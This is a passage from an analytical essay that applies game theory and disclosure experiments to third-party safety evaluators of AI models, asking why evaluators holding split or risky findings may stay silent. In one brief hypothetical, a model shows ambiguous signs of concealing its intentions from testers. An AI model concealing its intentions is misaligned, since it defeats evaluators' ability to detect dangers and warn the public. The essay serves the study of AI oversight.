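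The effect is strongest when two parties want opposite things. Suppose the first example also includes a critic who always wants the regulator to refuse approval. The developer's favourite test wins approval 60% of the time. Either side can bring this to 30% by running a perfect test, so neither can end up with a worse result than that. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that such rivals typically end up revealing everything. If some uncertainty remained, one side could gain by choosing a test that exploited it. Their proof covers parties who run separate tests with independent errors, which is closer to how evaluators work. It also needs only some of the parties to be opposed, so a few friendly evaluators would not undo the result.

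The central assumption is that each party can test the whole question, which evaluators with slices cannot do. Suppose a determined critic replaced the capability evaluator but still had access only to that slice. The critic could at most prove that the capability exists. This would raise the regulator's estimate of the risk to 30%, and the regulator would still approve the model. Ravindran and Cui acknowledge that their result fails when the parties have a very limited choice of tests. A version of it still holds if each party has one suitable test and can repeat it as often as it likes, but repeating a capability test would reveal nothing about an independent safeguard. They also cite earlier models in which each party can reveal only its own part of the truth and some of the truth stays hidden.

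Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, suggest a different use of competition, in which the reader listens to only one expert. In their example, a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each of two experts probably wants it adopted either way, but has a small chance of sharing the policymaker's aims. A policymaker who hears both may choose correctly little more than half the time. If the experts must first announce how they will report, and the policymaker then picks one to hear, the policymaker always chooses correctly. This is because an expert who planned to withhold anything could be passed over for a rival who offered to reveal slightly more. The result does not hold if the experts are certain to want the same thing.

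This mechanism requires each expert to know everything that matters to the policymaker. In the capability-and-safeguard example, hearing only one evaluator would make matters worse, because the reader could never become certain that the risk existed. The mechanism also requires the reader to choose the expert, but the developer usually chooses the evaluators. The mechanism is a better argument for letting the public, or a body acting for it, choose one evaluator with access to everything.

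A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that competition increases disclosure. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that people with no competitor chose noisy tests, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory predicts, and that the receivers followed their suggestions. When two competitors revealed information publicly, one after the other, they revealed more in total.

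### When each party sees only one part

Theorists have more recently studied parties who each know part of the truth. In *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders*, Su and Subramanian (2022) consider a reader who must guess which of four boxes in a square is the correct one. The probabilities are 10% for the top left, 20% for the top right, 40% for the bottom left and 30% for the bottom right. One sender knows the correct row and hopes the reader will pick a box in the top row. The other knows the correct column and hopes the reader will pick a box in the right column. If both told the truth, the reader would always guess correctly.

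Each sender must announce in advance how it will report. The row sender always reports first, and the column sender can adapt its report to the row sender's. The outcome can depend on which of them announces its plan first. If the row sender does, it plans to suggest "top" in two-thirds of the cases where the answer is "bottom", because it can count on the column sender's help. If the column sender announces first, it can threaten to answer every suggestion of "top" with "right", whatever it knows. The row sender then suggests "top" in only half of the "bottom" cases. More generally, the order of the announcements matters when the senders would cooperate in some situations and the one who reports second can make a credible threat.

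Su and Subramanian state that the reader guesses correctly a third of the time in the first arrangement and 40% of the time in the second. The one-third figure must be a mistake, because a reader who ignored both senders and always picked the bottom left would be right 40% of the time. The plans Su and Subramanian describe yield 40% in both arrangements. The reader therefore gains nothing from listening to the two senders, even though together they know the whole answer.

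Like these senders, each evaluator holds part of the evidence, and the parts settle the question only when someone combines them. But unlike the senders, most evaluators have no fixed outcome to push for, and they rarely commit publicly to a reporting plan. An evaluator may also be unable to adapt its report to another's, because its contract can forbid sharing findings with other evaluators before publication.

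*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, July 2026) asks what the reader can do when senders are only partially informed. In its main example, two sellers each know whether their own product is good, and a buyer can buy from one of them or from neither. The buyer gains from a good product and loses the same amount from a bad one. Each seller wants to make the sale and commits to a way of reporting.

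Suppose each product is good with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and the buyer tosses a coin when both look equally good. If both sellers are honest, seller A makes the sale when only its product is good (probability 1/4) and half the time when both are good (another 1/8), for a total of 3/8. If A always claims its product is good, the buyer learns nothing about it. But the buyer still buys from A whenever B admits to a bad product, because A's product is then a fair bet, and in this model the buyer takes fair bets. B's product is bad half the time, so bluffing raises A's chance of a sale from 3/8 to 1/2.

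Honesty can survive without any special rule when both products are likely to be good. If the buyer chooses A with probability p when both are good, honest reporting is stable exactly when

p × P(both good) ≥ P(only A good) and (1 − p) × P(both good) ≥ P(only B good).

With a fair coin and four equally likely cases, the left sides are 1/8 and the right sides 1/4, so honesty fails. If both products are good 49% of the time and each is the only good one 15% of the time, the left sides are 0.245 and honesty holds. A bluff wins sales mostly when the rival's product is bad, but a seller who sometimes bluffs loses the sales that an honest "good" would win when the rival's product is also good.

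A buyer can make honesty stable, whatever the odds, by committing to a suitable rule before the sellers choose how to report. One such rule is to choose A with a probability equal to the chance that only A is good plus half the chance that both are. If A bluffs and B admits to a bad product, the buyer now buys from A only half the time. If A bluffs and B proves its product good, the buyer chooses A a quarter of the time. Across both cases, A's total is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, the same as it would earn by being honest. The rule guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, but the sellers could settle on a different one.

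This model fits two developers competing for one contract better than two evaluators of one AI system. Evaluators do not compete for the reader's choice, and their partial evidence concerns a single risk rather than separate products. The model also assumes that each seller knows its own part for certain. Still, as in the model, whoever makes the decision can change what others reveal by committing to a rule in advance.

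In the capability-and-safeguard example, the regulator could commit to refusing every model unless an evaluator showed that the capability was absent or that the safeguard held. An evaluator could show this in 91% of cases, and the developer would then want the finding published. In the remaining 9%, nobody could show it and the regulator would refuse the model. Dividing the evidence would no longer hide anything, even if the evaluators never spoke to each other. But the regulator would need the power to refuse, and would have to use it against a model that it initially thought was 91% likely to be safe.

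### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

Without such a rule, a developer might avoid tests whose results it would have to publish. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) reaches the paradoxical conclusion that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if the law requires disclosure.

Suppose, as in the earlier theory of disclosure, that a test result lies between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely, and that the seller wants buyers to expect a high one. Testing costs 0.05. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers can't tell an untested product from one with a bad result that the seller is hiding. If they expect sellers to test, they take silence to mean the worst possible result, 0. The seller can expect 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from testing and publishing, so it tests. If the law compels sellers to publish every result, and buyers believe that sellers comply,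 buyers infer that a silent seller hasn't tested and expect the average result, 0.5. Testing would give the seller the same 0.5 on average, minus the 0.05 cost, so it doesn't test.

A seller may still test if very good results bring a disproportionate reward, as they do under the regulator's 50% standard. For a model that starts out 30% likely to be safe, a perfect test raises the chance of approval from zero to 30%, so the developer has reason to test even if it must publish the result. For a model that starts out 91% likely to be safe, the same test lowers the chance of approval from 100% to 91%. The incentive not to test is strongest for models that people already presume to be safe.

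*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) studies how strictly an agency should enforce a duty to disclose. One of its motivating cases is the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked long use to heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of these dangers before the withdrawal. In the paper's model, a firm pays for a trial that may prove inconclusive, and an agency inspects firms and fines those that conceal bad results. Stricter enforcement leads firms to hide less, but also to test less. A firm gains less from testing when it risks a fine for publishing only the good results. Inspections that find nothing also reassure the public about untested products, so the firm has less need to test.

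Dahm and colleagues still find that enforcement is often worthwhile, although in one of their examples it works best when it is imperfect and the fine is below the maximum. Their result qualifies the case for penalising evaluators or developers that conceal findings, because a penalty can lead to the disclosure of existing findings but may also lead a developer to commission fewer tests. A developer could pay for separate tests of the capability and the safeguard, publish a reassuring summary of each, and never commission a test of whether the capability remains usable with the safeguard on.

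The most direct solution is to make testing compulsory as well, an option whose merits Matthews and Postlewaite also discuss. The law would then have to specify what the tests must cover, or a developer could comply by using a test that 3/7 of unsafe models pass. If a risk depends on several conditions, the law would have to require a test of those conditions together.

Public records of tests can also help, depending on what they contain. In earlier work that Dahm and colleagues describe, a registry of clinical trials, which shows whether a firm has run a trial, did not solve selective reporting. A voluntary database of results did, because a firm with no results could prove that it had none, and readers could then treat any other firm's silence as a sign of bad results.

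Competitors could also do the testing. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, point out that firms have reason to test their rivals' products for violations, since a proven violation can keep a product off the market. They find that a regulator's own tests discourage this and can weaken firms' efforts to comply. In an industry with a moderate number of firms, each selling good products under a well-known name, the regulator can do better by only verifying the evidence that rivals bring. Rival AI developers could test a model once it is on sale, but they normally have no access before release and cannot inspect its internals afterwards.

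An evaluator working inside the company could test the model earlier. If the evaluator could also choose its own tests, the developer could no longer avoid a finding by declining to commission the test that would produce it.

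## Theory of coordination: why evaluators who would publish together may each stay silent

An evaluator that has found a danger and is free to publish may still want to wait for the others. A developer can more easily stop working with one critic than with a whole group, and one evaluator's report may show too little of the danger to convince anyone.

### A publication game

Suppose several evaluators hold findings that together show a model to be dangerous. Each must decide whether to publish without knowing what the others will do. If all of them publish, each gains 4. If an evaluator publishes and any other does not, it loses 6, mainly in future access. An evaluator that stays silent gets 0. The numbers are only illustrative. With two evaluators, A and B, the payoffs (A's first) are:

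| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 4, 4 | −6, 0 |
| A stays silent | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

If evaluators don't randomize, the game has two equilibria, one in which all of them publish and one in which all stay silent. An evaluator that expects all the others to publish gets 4 by publishing and 0 by staying silent. If it expects at least one other to stay silent, publishing brings −6, so it does better to stay silent too. Every evaluator prefers the equilibrium in which all publish, but none can move the group there from silence by changing only its own choice. Silent evaluators aren't free-riding, because they gain nothing from the others' reports.

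Economists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though each is tempted to chase a passing hare.

Let p be the probability that all the others publish. Publishing is worthwhile if

4p − 6(1 − p) ≥ 0, which gives p ≥ 0.6.

If there are n evaluators and each of the others publishes independently with probability q, then p = qⁿ⁻¹, so q must be at least 0.6 to the power 1/(n − 1). With two evaluators, each must therefore be at least 60% sure that the other will publish. The threshold for each colleague rises to about 77% with three evaluators and about 88% with five. If one of five evaluators is 80% sure of each colleague, the chance that all four colleagues publish is 41%, and publishing would lose 1.9 on average.

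These figures assume that the evaluators choose independently. If the others were certain to act alike, 60% confidence would be enough in a group of any size. If a lone publisher lost 1 instead of 6, the three figures would fall to 20%, 45% and 67%. If the loss stayed at 6 but any three reports out of five were enough to bring the gain of 4, each evaluator would need to be only about 45% sure of each of the others.

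### The electronic mail game

Evaluators could try to reassure each other by exchanging messages. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described the electronic mail game, in which this fails even though almost every message arrives. The version here follows the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), but uses the payoffs of the publication game and takes its starting odds from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

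There is a 49% chance that the model has a serious problem. If it does, evaluators A and B face the publication game. If it doesn't, anyone who publishes a warning loses 6. Only A learns which is the case. If there is a problem, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each evaluator sees how many messages its own computer has sent. The argument then runs as follows:

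1. If there is no problem, A stays silent.
2. Suppose B receives nothing. Either there is no problem (51%) or the first message got lost (49% × 1%, or about 0.5%). B is 99% sure that there is no problem and stays silent.
3. Suppose A knows of a problem but receives no confirmation. Either its message got lost (1%) or B's confirmation did (99% × 1%, or 0.99%). A therefore puts the chance that B received the message at 0.99/1.99, or 49.7%. If B did not, B stays silent, by step 2. A needs to be 60% sure that B will publish, so A stays silent too.
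4. Suppose B has received the message and confirmed it, but hears nothing more. Either the confirmation got lost, which leaves A in the position of step 3, or A's reply did. B again puts the chance of the better case at 49.7% and stays silent.

The same reasoning applies after every further message. On average the computers send 100 messages before one gets lost, and the evaluators stay silent however many arrive. If the problem were common knowledge, publishing together would be an equilibrium. The lecture notes call this a sharp discontinuity, because no finite number of layers of knowledge is enough.

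Two people arranging to meet for lunch coordinate much better than this because they don't send automatic confirmations. A treats silence as bad news only because a reply was due. Suppose A sends one message and neither side expects an answer. A is 99% sure that B knows about the problem, so publishing is worth 3.9 on average, and B knows that A will publish. Both therefore publish in 99% of the cases where there is a problem.

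In *Three is a crowd*, De Jaegher and Rosenkranz (2009) review work by Binmore and Samuelson, who found that such efficient arrangements become possible once the players themselves decide whether to confirm. Two players can still get stuck demanding long chains of confirmations from each other, but later work gives reasons to expect that they won't. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz find that these reasons are not enough when there are three or more players. In a group of n players, the one who knows of the opportunity might write to each of the others separately and wait for each to confirm, so 2(n − 1) messages have to arrive. If the players passed one message round in a circle, only n messages would have to arrive. For five evaluators and a 5% chance of losing each message, all the necessary messages arrive 66% of the time in the first arrangement and 77% in the second. But a player who receives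 a message can't tell that the sender is trying to switch to the better arrangement, so larger groups need formal rules about who talks to whom.

*Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2002) shows that joint action can still fail when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet together. A neutral mediator might work better. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* introduces a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and shows that they can then take the risky joint action as long as messages rarely fail. In the publication game, if a mediator wrote privately to five evaluators and each message had a 1% chance of failing, each recipient could be 96% sure that the other four had received the message too. This is well above the 60% needed, so each recipient would have reason to publish if they expected the others to act on the message.

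### Global games

Evaluators may also be slightly unsure of the payoffs, for example how harshly the developer would treat a lone critic. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) analysed games in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. They found that when two players have two options each, this small doubt can leave only one reasonable outcome.

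If we rescale the publication game so that publishing alone is worth 0 and publishing together is worth 1, silence is worth 0.6. Suppose that two evaluators each have only a private estimate of the value of silence, which is off by at most 0.01. Before making the estimate, each thought almost any value was possible, including values above 1, perhaps because any publication would bring a ruinous lawsuit, and values below 0, perhaps because concealment is a crime.

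An evaluator whose estimate is above 1 stays silent whatever the other does. If an evaluator's estimate is just below 1, the other's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so there is almost a 50% chance that it is above 1 and the other stays silent. Publishing is then worth little more than 0.5, while silence is worth nearly 1, so this evaluator stays silent too. An evaluator with a slightly lower estimate then has the same reason to stay silent, and the argument repeats down to 0.5. Similarly, an evaluator whose estimate is below 0 always publishes, which makes publishing attractive to one whose estimate is just above 0, and so on up to 0.5.

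The two chains meet at 0.5, however small the errors are. Since silence is worth 0.6, both evaluators stay silent, even though each is certain that publishing together would be better for both. They would publish only if the gain from joint publication exceeded the loss from publishing alone.

Larger groups find it harder to coordinate. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson extend the argument to any number of players. An evaluator at the turning point considers every ranking of the n estimates equally likely, so the chance that all the others have lower estimates than its own, and therefore publish, is 1/n. If success requires everyone, evaluators publish only when silence is worth less than 1/n. In the original payoffs, this means the gain from joint publication must be more than n − 1 times the loss from publishing alone. With a loss of 6, the gain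 must exceed 6 for two evaluators, 12 for three and 24 for five.

Few evaluators would reason through such a chain, but they may not need to. Morris and Shin (2000) show in *Global Games* that a much simpler rule often leads to the same choice. A player who has no idea what the others will do can treat every possible number of participants as equally likely and choose the best action on that basis.

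The result depends on the kind of doubt. In the argument above, everyone is unsure about the same quantity. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance of meeting an irresistible hare. For an evaluator, the hare might be a sudden fear of losing an unrelated contract. If each evaluator has such a reason for silence with probability ε, publishing together remains an equilibrium as long as (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 0.6. With five evaluators, ε can be as high as about 12%. Van Damme and Carlsson think that neither kind of doubt is the right one to assume in general and that the choice depends on the case. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that slight doubt about payoffs still leaves a single outcome in a much wider class of games, but that outcome may depend on fine details of the errors.

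Evaluators of the same developer probably face both kinds. None of them knows how the developer will react to criticism, and each judges this from its own dealings with the developer. The theory predicts silence under these conditions.

### What changes if evaluators may talk

Confidentiality terms can create both problems at once. The sample terms that OpenAI released bar evaluators from telling each other what they found, and evaluators may also know little about each other's freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the report only for confidential material and that the conclusions would not need its approval. OpenAI still had the legal right to block publication. METR could judge from experience how reliable the understanding was, but another evaluator would have had to guess.

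Publishing the terms would remove some of this guesswork. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Morris and Shin argue that public information has more influence than its content alone would give it, because everyone who hears it also learns what others have heard. If a developer publicly promised not to punish critical reports, each evaluator would therefore have less to fear and would know that the others did too.

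If evaluators could talk freely, the failure in the electronic mail game would disappear. A call with all of them can create common knowledge, and two evaluators could coordinate with a single message. The prediction of silence from global games would also no longer follow, because evaluators who compared their estimates would no longer have private ones. In the earlier example, talking would first let the three evaluators discover the danger, which none of them knows about until they combine their findings.

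Talking does not remove the bad equilibrium, because evaluators who expect each other to stay silent after the call will stay silent themselves. A promise to publish is credible only if the evaluator has an incentive to keep it. Morris and Shin examine this by modifying a similar game so that a player gains or loses a little when the *other* player takes the risky action. If players who hold back gain nothing from the other's risk, there is an equilibrium in which they report their estimates honestly and reach the best joint outcome. If they do gain, each wants to encourage the other to take the risk even when it plans to hold back, so full honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

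The publication game falls on the favourable side of this line, because a silent evaluator gets 0 whatever the others do. Real evaluators might not, because one that wants the public to be warned but also wants to keep its access would be glad to see a colleague publish and take the blame. Its assurance that "we'll publish if you do" would then be less credible. Van Damme and Carlsson add a more general warning with a bet that wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. They believe many people would hesitate even after talking it over, and with good reason, since they would need to be 90% sure that the other person would accept.

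A binding arrangement would be safer than a promise. If an escrow released the findings only once every evaluator had submitted theirs, no evaluator could publish alone. Talking to each other would not help evaluators if the developer used a legal right to block their reports.

### When one report is enough

Some findings need no support from other findings. If a model gave testers a workable plan for a biological attack, one credible report would be enough to alarm the public, but each evaluator may leave that report to someone else. Diekmann studied this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and linked it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had observed among witnesses to emergencies.

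Suppose that N evaluators all hold the same alarming finding. Each gains U if at least one of them publishes, and each one that publishes pays a cost K, which is smaller than U. If they are all alike and can't agree on who should act, each stays silent with some probability q. An evaluator that publishes gets U − K for certain. One that stays silent gets U unless all the N − 1 others stay silent too, so it expects U(1 − qᴺ⁻¹). In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise everyone would make the same choice and someone would gain by doing the opposite. This gives

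qᴺ⁻¹ = K/U, so q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)),

which is the formula that Diekmann (1993) gives. The probability that nobody publishes is qᴺ, or (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). If the cost is half the benefit, the results are:

| Evaluators with the finding | Chance that each one publishes | Chance that nobody publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |

A single evaluator always publishes, because it gains more than it loses by doing so. Each additional evaluator makes the others less willing to publish, so much so that the overall chance of a report falls. This is ordinary free-riding, unlike the weaker disclosure that Kartik and colleagues found among parties with separate evidence.

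The game also has N other equilibria, in each of which one particular evaluator publishes and the rest rely on it. The evaluators could reach one of these by agreeing in advance who reports what. Without such an agreement, simple remedies may not work. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, considers a scheme that takes volunteers anonymously and picks only one to act. The chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the size of the group. Letting the evaluators watch each other may only cause delay. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, shows that players who can observe each other must decide how long to wait for someone else to go first, and that waiting itself leaves them worse off. For evaluators, the losses from waiting could include harm to users who had not been warned.

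*Let George Do It* points out that many large groups have overcome free-riding, so the prediction does not always hold. It also assumes that each publisher bears the full burden of publishing. If publishers instead share one fixed burden equally, because a developer can spread only so much retaliation over its critics, the chance that nobody publishes falls from 25% to 11% with two evaluators, and from 42% to about 22% with five. Larger groups are still more likely to stay silent, but the difference is smaller.

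### Which findings need company

An evaluator can report a danger on its own if its slice contains the whole danger. In the earlier three-evaluator example, the hacking evaluator could have done so if the model had complied with anyone who asked. Because the model refused, the danger was visible only when the hacking evaluator's finding was combined with the third evaluator's. An evaluator that published either finding alone would take a risk for a report that might look unimportant.

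Findings that depend on judgement may also need support from other evaluators, even when every evaluator has seen all the evidence. Suppose three teams notice ambiguous signs that a model conceals its intentions. A developer could dismiss one team's interpretation more easily than one that all three had reached separately.

Dividing the evidence therefore makes a combined danger harder to report, but it removes the volunteer's dilemma for a single finding, since an evaluator that is the only one to hold it can't leave publication to anyone else. However, a developer can then suppress the finding by blocking one report. Suppose that a developer blocks each report independently with probability b, and that the harm to an evaluator from publishing is half the benefit. A sole holder's finding stays hidden with probability b. If two evaluators hold it and can't coordinate, it stays hidden 25%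 of the time for any b up to one half, because each volunteers more often when the other is more likely to be blocked. Overlap without coordination thus helps the public only if the developer blocks more than a quarter of reports. If the two could agree that one would publish and the other would do so if the first report were blocked, the finding would stay hidden with probability b². At b = 0.1, that is 1%, compared with 10% for a sole holder.

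Evaluators may not know which situation they are in. An evaluator that has seen only its own part of the evidence can't be sure whether another team has the same finding, or whether a finding that looks minor completes another team's.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

Evaluators often test one model after another for the same developers, and Morris and Shin note that repeated play often lets players do better than they would in a single game. Suppose two evaluators face the payoffs of the publication game, except that a silent evaluator gains 5 if the other publishes, because the public is warned and the silent one keeps its access. In a single round, each evaluator now does better by staying silent, whatever the other does.

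Suppose each round is followed by another with probability d, and each evaluator publishes for as long as the other has always done so. Publishing every time brings an expected total of 4/(1 − d). Staying silent once brings 5 in that round and nothing afterwards, because the other evaluator never publishes again. Publishing is therefore at least as good when 4/(1 − d) ≥ 5, which means d is at least 20%.

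Permanent silence is also an equilibrium, so the evaluators still have to trust each other. If d is 60% and each evaluator either follows this rule or always stays silent, an evaluator benefits from following the rule only if it is at least 55% sure that the other follows it too. Each evaluator must also be able to tell when the other withholds a finding. If contracts keep them from comparing findings, an evaluator that hid a problem looks the same as one that found none.

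Repetition can also support silence if the developer decides who returns. Suppose that each future evaluation is worth 1 to an evaluator, through fees, access or the chance to learn. The developer invites a silent evaluator back each time with probability r, but never again invites an evaluator that has published an unwelcome finding, even if every evaluator has done so. Future evaluations are then worth r/(1 − r) in total to a silent evaluator. When r is above 80%, this exceeds the 4 that the evaluator would gain from joint publication. Silence is then the best choice whatever the others do, so more trust among the evaluators would not lead them to publish.

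The same concern for the future would encourage evaluators to publish if a regulator or an independent fund chose them and preferred those with a record of candour. Public reputation could have a similar effect, since an evaluator caught hiding a danger would be much less useful to any developer that wanted a credible report. A developer can also gain credibility by inviting back evaluators that have criticised it. But these reputations can form only if outsiders eventually learn what evaluators withheld and why a developer stopped working with them.

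## Experiments on silence, coordination and who pays the auditor

The theories of disclosure and coordination assume that people work out what others will do and what others expect of them. Economists have tested how well this assumption holds, mostly by having students play the games for money. In a field experiment in India, researchers changed how working auditors got their clients and how they were paid.

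### How people read silence

In the simplest theory, readers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, so nobody with checkable evidence gains by hiding it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game in which a sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so withholding bad news was a sensible response. Readers of safety reports probably resemble these receivers, since they rarely learn what a report left out.

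Benndorf, Kübler and Normann find across several experiments that unravelling is usually incomplete and that some people whose information is not the worst still hide it.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, measured the mistakes of both senders and receivers of evidence in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. A computer picks a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn holds balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares are reversed. The sender sees the colour of the urn and some balls drawn from it, and can show some of these balls to the receiver but cannot fake any. The receiver then estimates the probability that the urn is red. The sender earns more when the estimate is higher, while the receiver does best by being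 accurate. After each of 30 rounds, both players see the true colour and all the balls the sender could have shown. The main results come from the last 15 rounds, when the players had some experience.

In the simplest version, the sender drew one ball and could show or hide it. In theory, senders should hide only Ds, if anything, and so show at least 78% of the balls they drew, but they showed 66%. Receivers who saw nothing overestimated by about 10 percentage points, given what senders were hiding. When senders drew three balls and could show all of them, receivers who saw nothing overestimated by about 15 points. Even regular feedback did not make these receivers sceptical enough.

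### Choosing which results to show

A short report can mislead without leaving an obvious gap, because its writer can pick the best of many results. Farina and colleagues tested this by letting some senders choose which one or three balls to show from a draw of 10 or 50. Receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn.

The table shows how much receivers learned, measured as the correlation between their estimates and the urn's true colour. A correlation of 0 means they learned nothing, and 1 means they always knew the colour. The "ideal reader" knows how senders behave on average and draws the right conclusion from every message.

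| Balls the sender could show | Share of these that senders showed | Correlation for an ideal reader | Correlation for actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 66% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 63% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 97% | 0.39 | 0.15 |

When senders had many balls to choose from, they almost stopped hiding evidence and showed their best balls instead. Receivers learned about as much from the best three of 10 balls as from three balls that senders could only show or hide, but very little from the best three of 50. In 10 draws, a yellow urn yields three or more As only 7% of the time, compared with 90% for a red urn, so three As are strong evidence that the urn is red. In 50 draws, a yellow urn yields at least three As 89% of the time, so three As are almost no evidence of a red urn.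 Similarly, three reassuring test results are much stronger evidence if an evaluator ran 10 tests than if it ran 50.

Receivers partly understood this. When a sender showed a single A, receivers' average estimate was 82% if it was the only ball drawn and 64% if the sender had drawn 50. The first estimate is correct for a ball that nobody has selected. With 50 balls, the correct estimate would have been barely above 50% if every sender with an A had shown it. Some did not, which made an A somewhat more informative, but receivers in this version still overestimated by about 10 points on average.

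Receivers misjudged selected evidence about as badly as they misjudged silence. Selection did more damage overall because it occurred in almost every round when the draw was large, whereas senders who could not select stayed silent only about a third of the time. The damage could be greater outside the laboratory, where readers often don't know how many results the writer had to choose from.

Requiring senders to fill all their slots would change little when they have many balls to choose from, because they already fill nearly all the slots. Simulations by Farina and colleagues suggest that even with a single ball, compulsory disclosure would raise the correlation from 0.32 to at most 0.34. Adding slots can help much more. Going from one slot to three raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 with 10 balls drawn, but brought no improvement with 50. The number of results in a report therefore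 matters mainly in relation to the number left out.

Compulsory disclosure helps so little partly because some senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, used silence honestly. When the urn was red they showed their best balls, but when it was yellow they avoided showing balls that would suggest red. They made up 9% of senders in the version with three of 10 balls and 17% in the version with three of 50. In the first version they earned about 32 points per round, compared with 60 for senders who simply showed their best balls. Some people will give up nearly half their earnings to avoid misleading a stranger, which supports the idea that some evaluators care about accuracy for its own sake. But these senders were a minority, and the most they could earn in a round was $1.20, whereas an evaluator may have to risk its access to a developer's future models.

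*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders disclosed more bad news when they had two attributes to report instead of one. They expected receivers to become suspicious if they disclosed only one of the two, but receivers did not become more sceptical. Similarly, an evaluator publishing a hacking result might include a bad biology result because leaving it out would look odd. That pressure could weaken once evaluators learned that readers seldom notice such omissions.

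Cao and Sun (2026) point out in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* that the findings of Jin and Farina and their colleagues show some scepticism, but too little. Cao and Sun model the extreme case, in which readers simply average whatever they see, and examine how the layout of the evidence could protect them. Suppose two opposed camps own equal numbers of studies. In each camp, a fifth of the studies give a result of 9 and the rest give 4, so the true average is 5. If one camp publishes only its 9s, the other publishes only its 4s, and each fills half the space, readers see an average of 6.5. If each study instead has its own fixed space, which stays empty when the owner withholds the result, readers see one 9 for every four 4s and the average is 5. This protection needs a camp on each side, so it would not work if all the evaluators leaned the same way.

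### Several senders

In laboratory experiments, competition leads people to disclose more evidence, but those who receive it do not always benefit. Sheth (2021), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, found that competition between senders increased disclosure and left receivers better off. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that competing sellers disclosed more. When bidding, buyers only partly allowed for the sellers' selectiveness. In an earlier version of that experiment, competition left buyers no better off.

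Evaluators who depend on the same developer are not rivals in this way, so we can learn little from these results about whether they would publish less as their number grew. Kartik and colleagues predict that they would if there is a disclosure cost.

### When the most cautious member decides

In the publication game of the previous section, a single silent evaluator could spoil the others' effort. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a game with the same weakness. Each student in a group chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned, in dollars,

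0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, but every student prefers the one where everyone chooses 7.

As in the publication game, people in a larger group need more confidence in each of the other members. If the others each choose either 1 or 7 independently, a student in a pair should choose 7 when at least 50% sure that the partner will, but a student in a group of 15 must be about 95% sure that each of the other 14 will.

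Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played the game for ten rounds. About a third of the students chose 7 in the first round and very few chose 1, but no group's lowest effort was above 4. Students who had chosen high numbers lost money and became more cautious. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort in every group was 1, and in the tenth round 72% of students chose 1. Pairs who stayed together did far better, and most settled on 7.

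So the large groups got worse with experience, even though every member wanted the better outcome. Evaluators who each wait for all the others could fail in the same way if even one or two are nervous. An arrangement that needs only two evaluators, or only some members of a larger group, looks much safer than one that needs everybody.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) examined the effect of slight doubt about payoffs in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. Players in groups of 15 repeatedly chose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid out only if enough members chose it. In some sessions everyone saw the exact size of the risky payment, while in others each player saw a slightly inaccurate private estimate. Theory predicts a single outcome with private estimates and several possible outcomes when everyone sees the same number.

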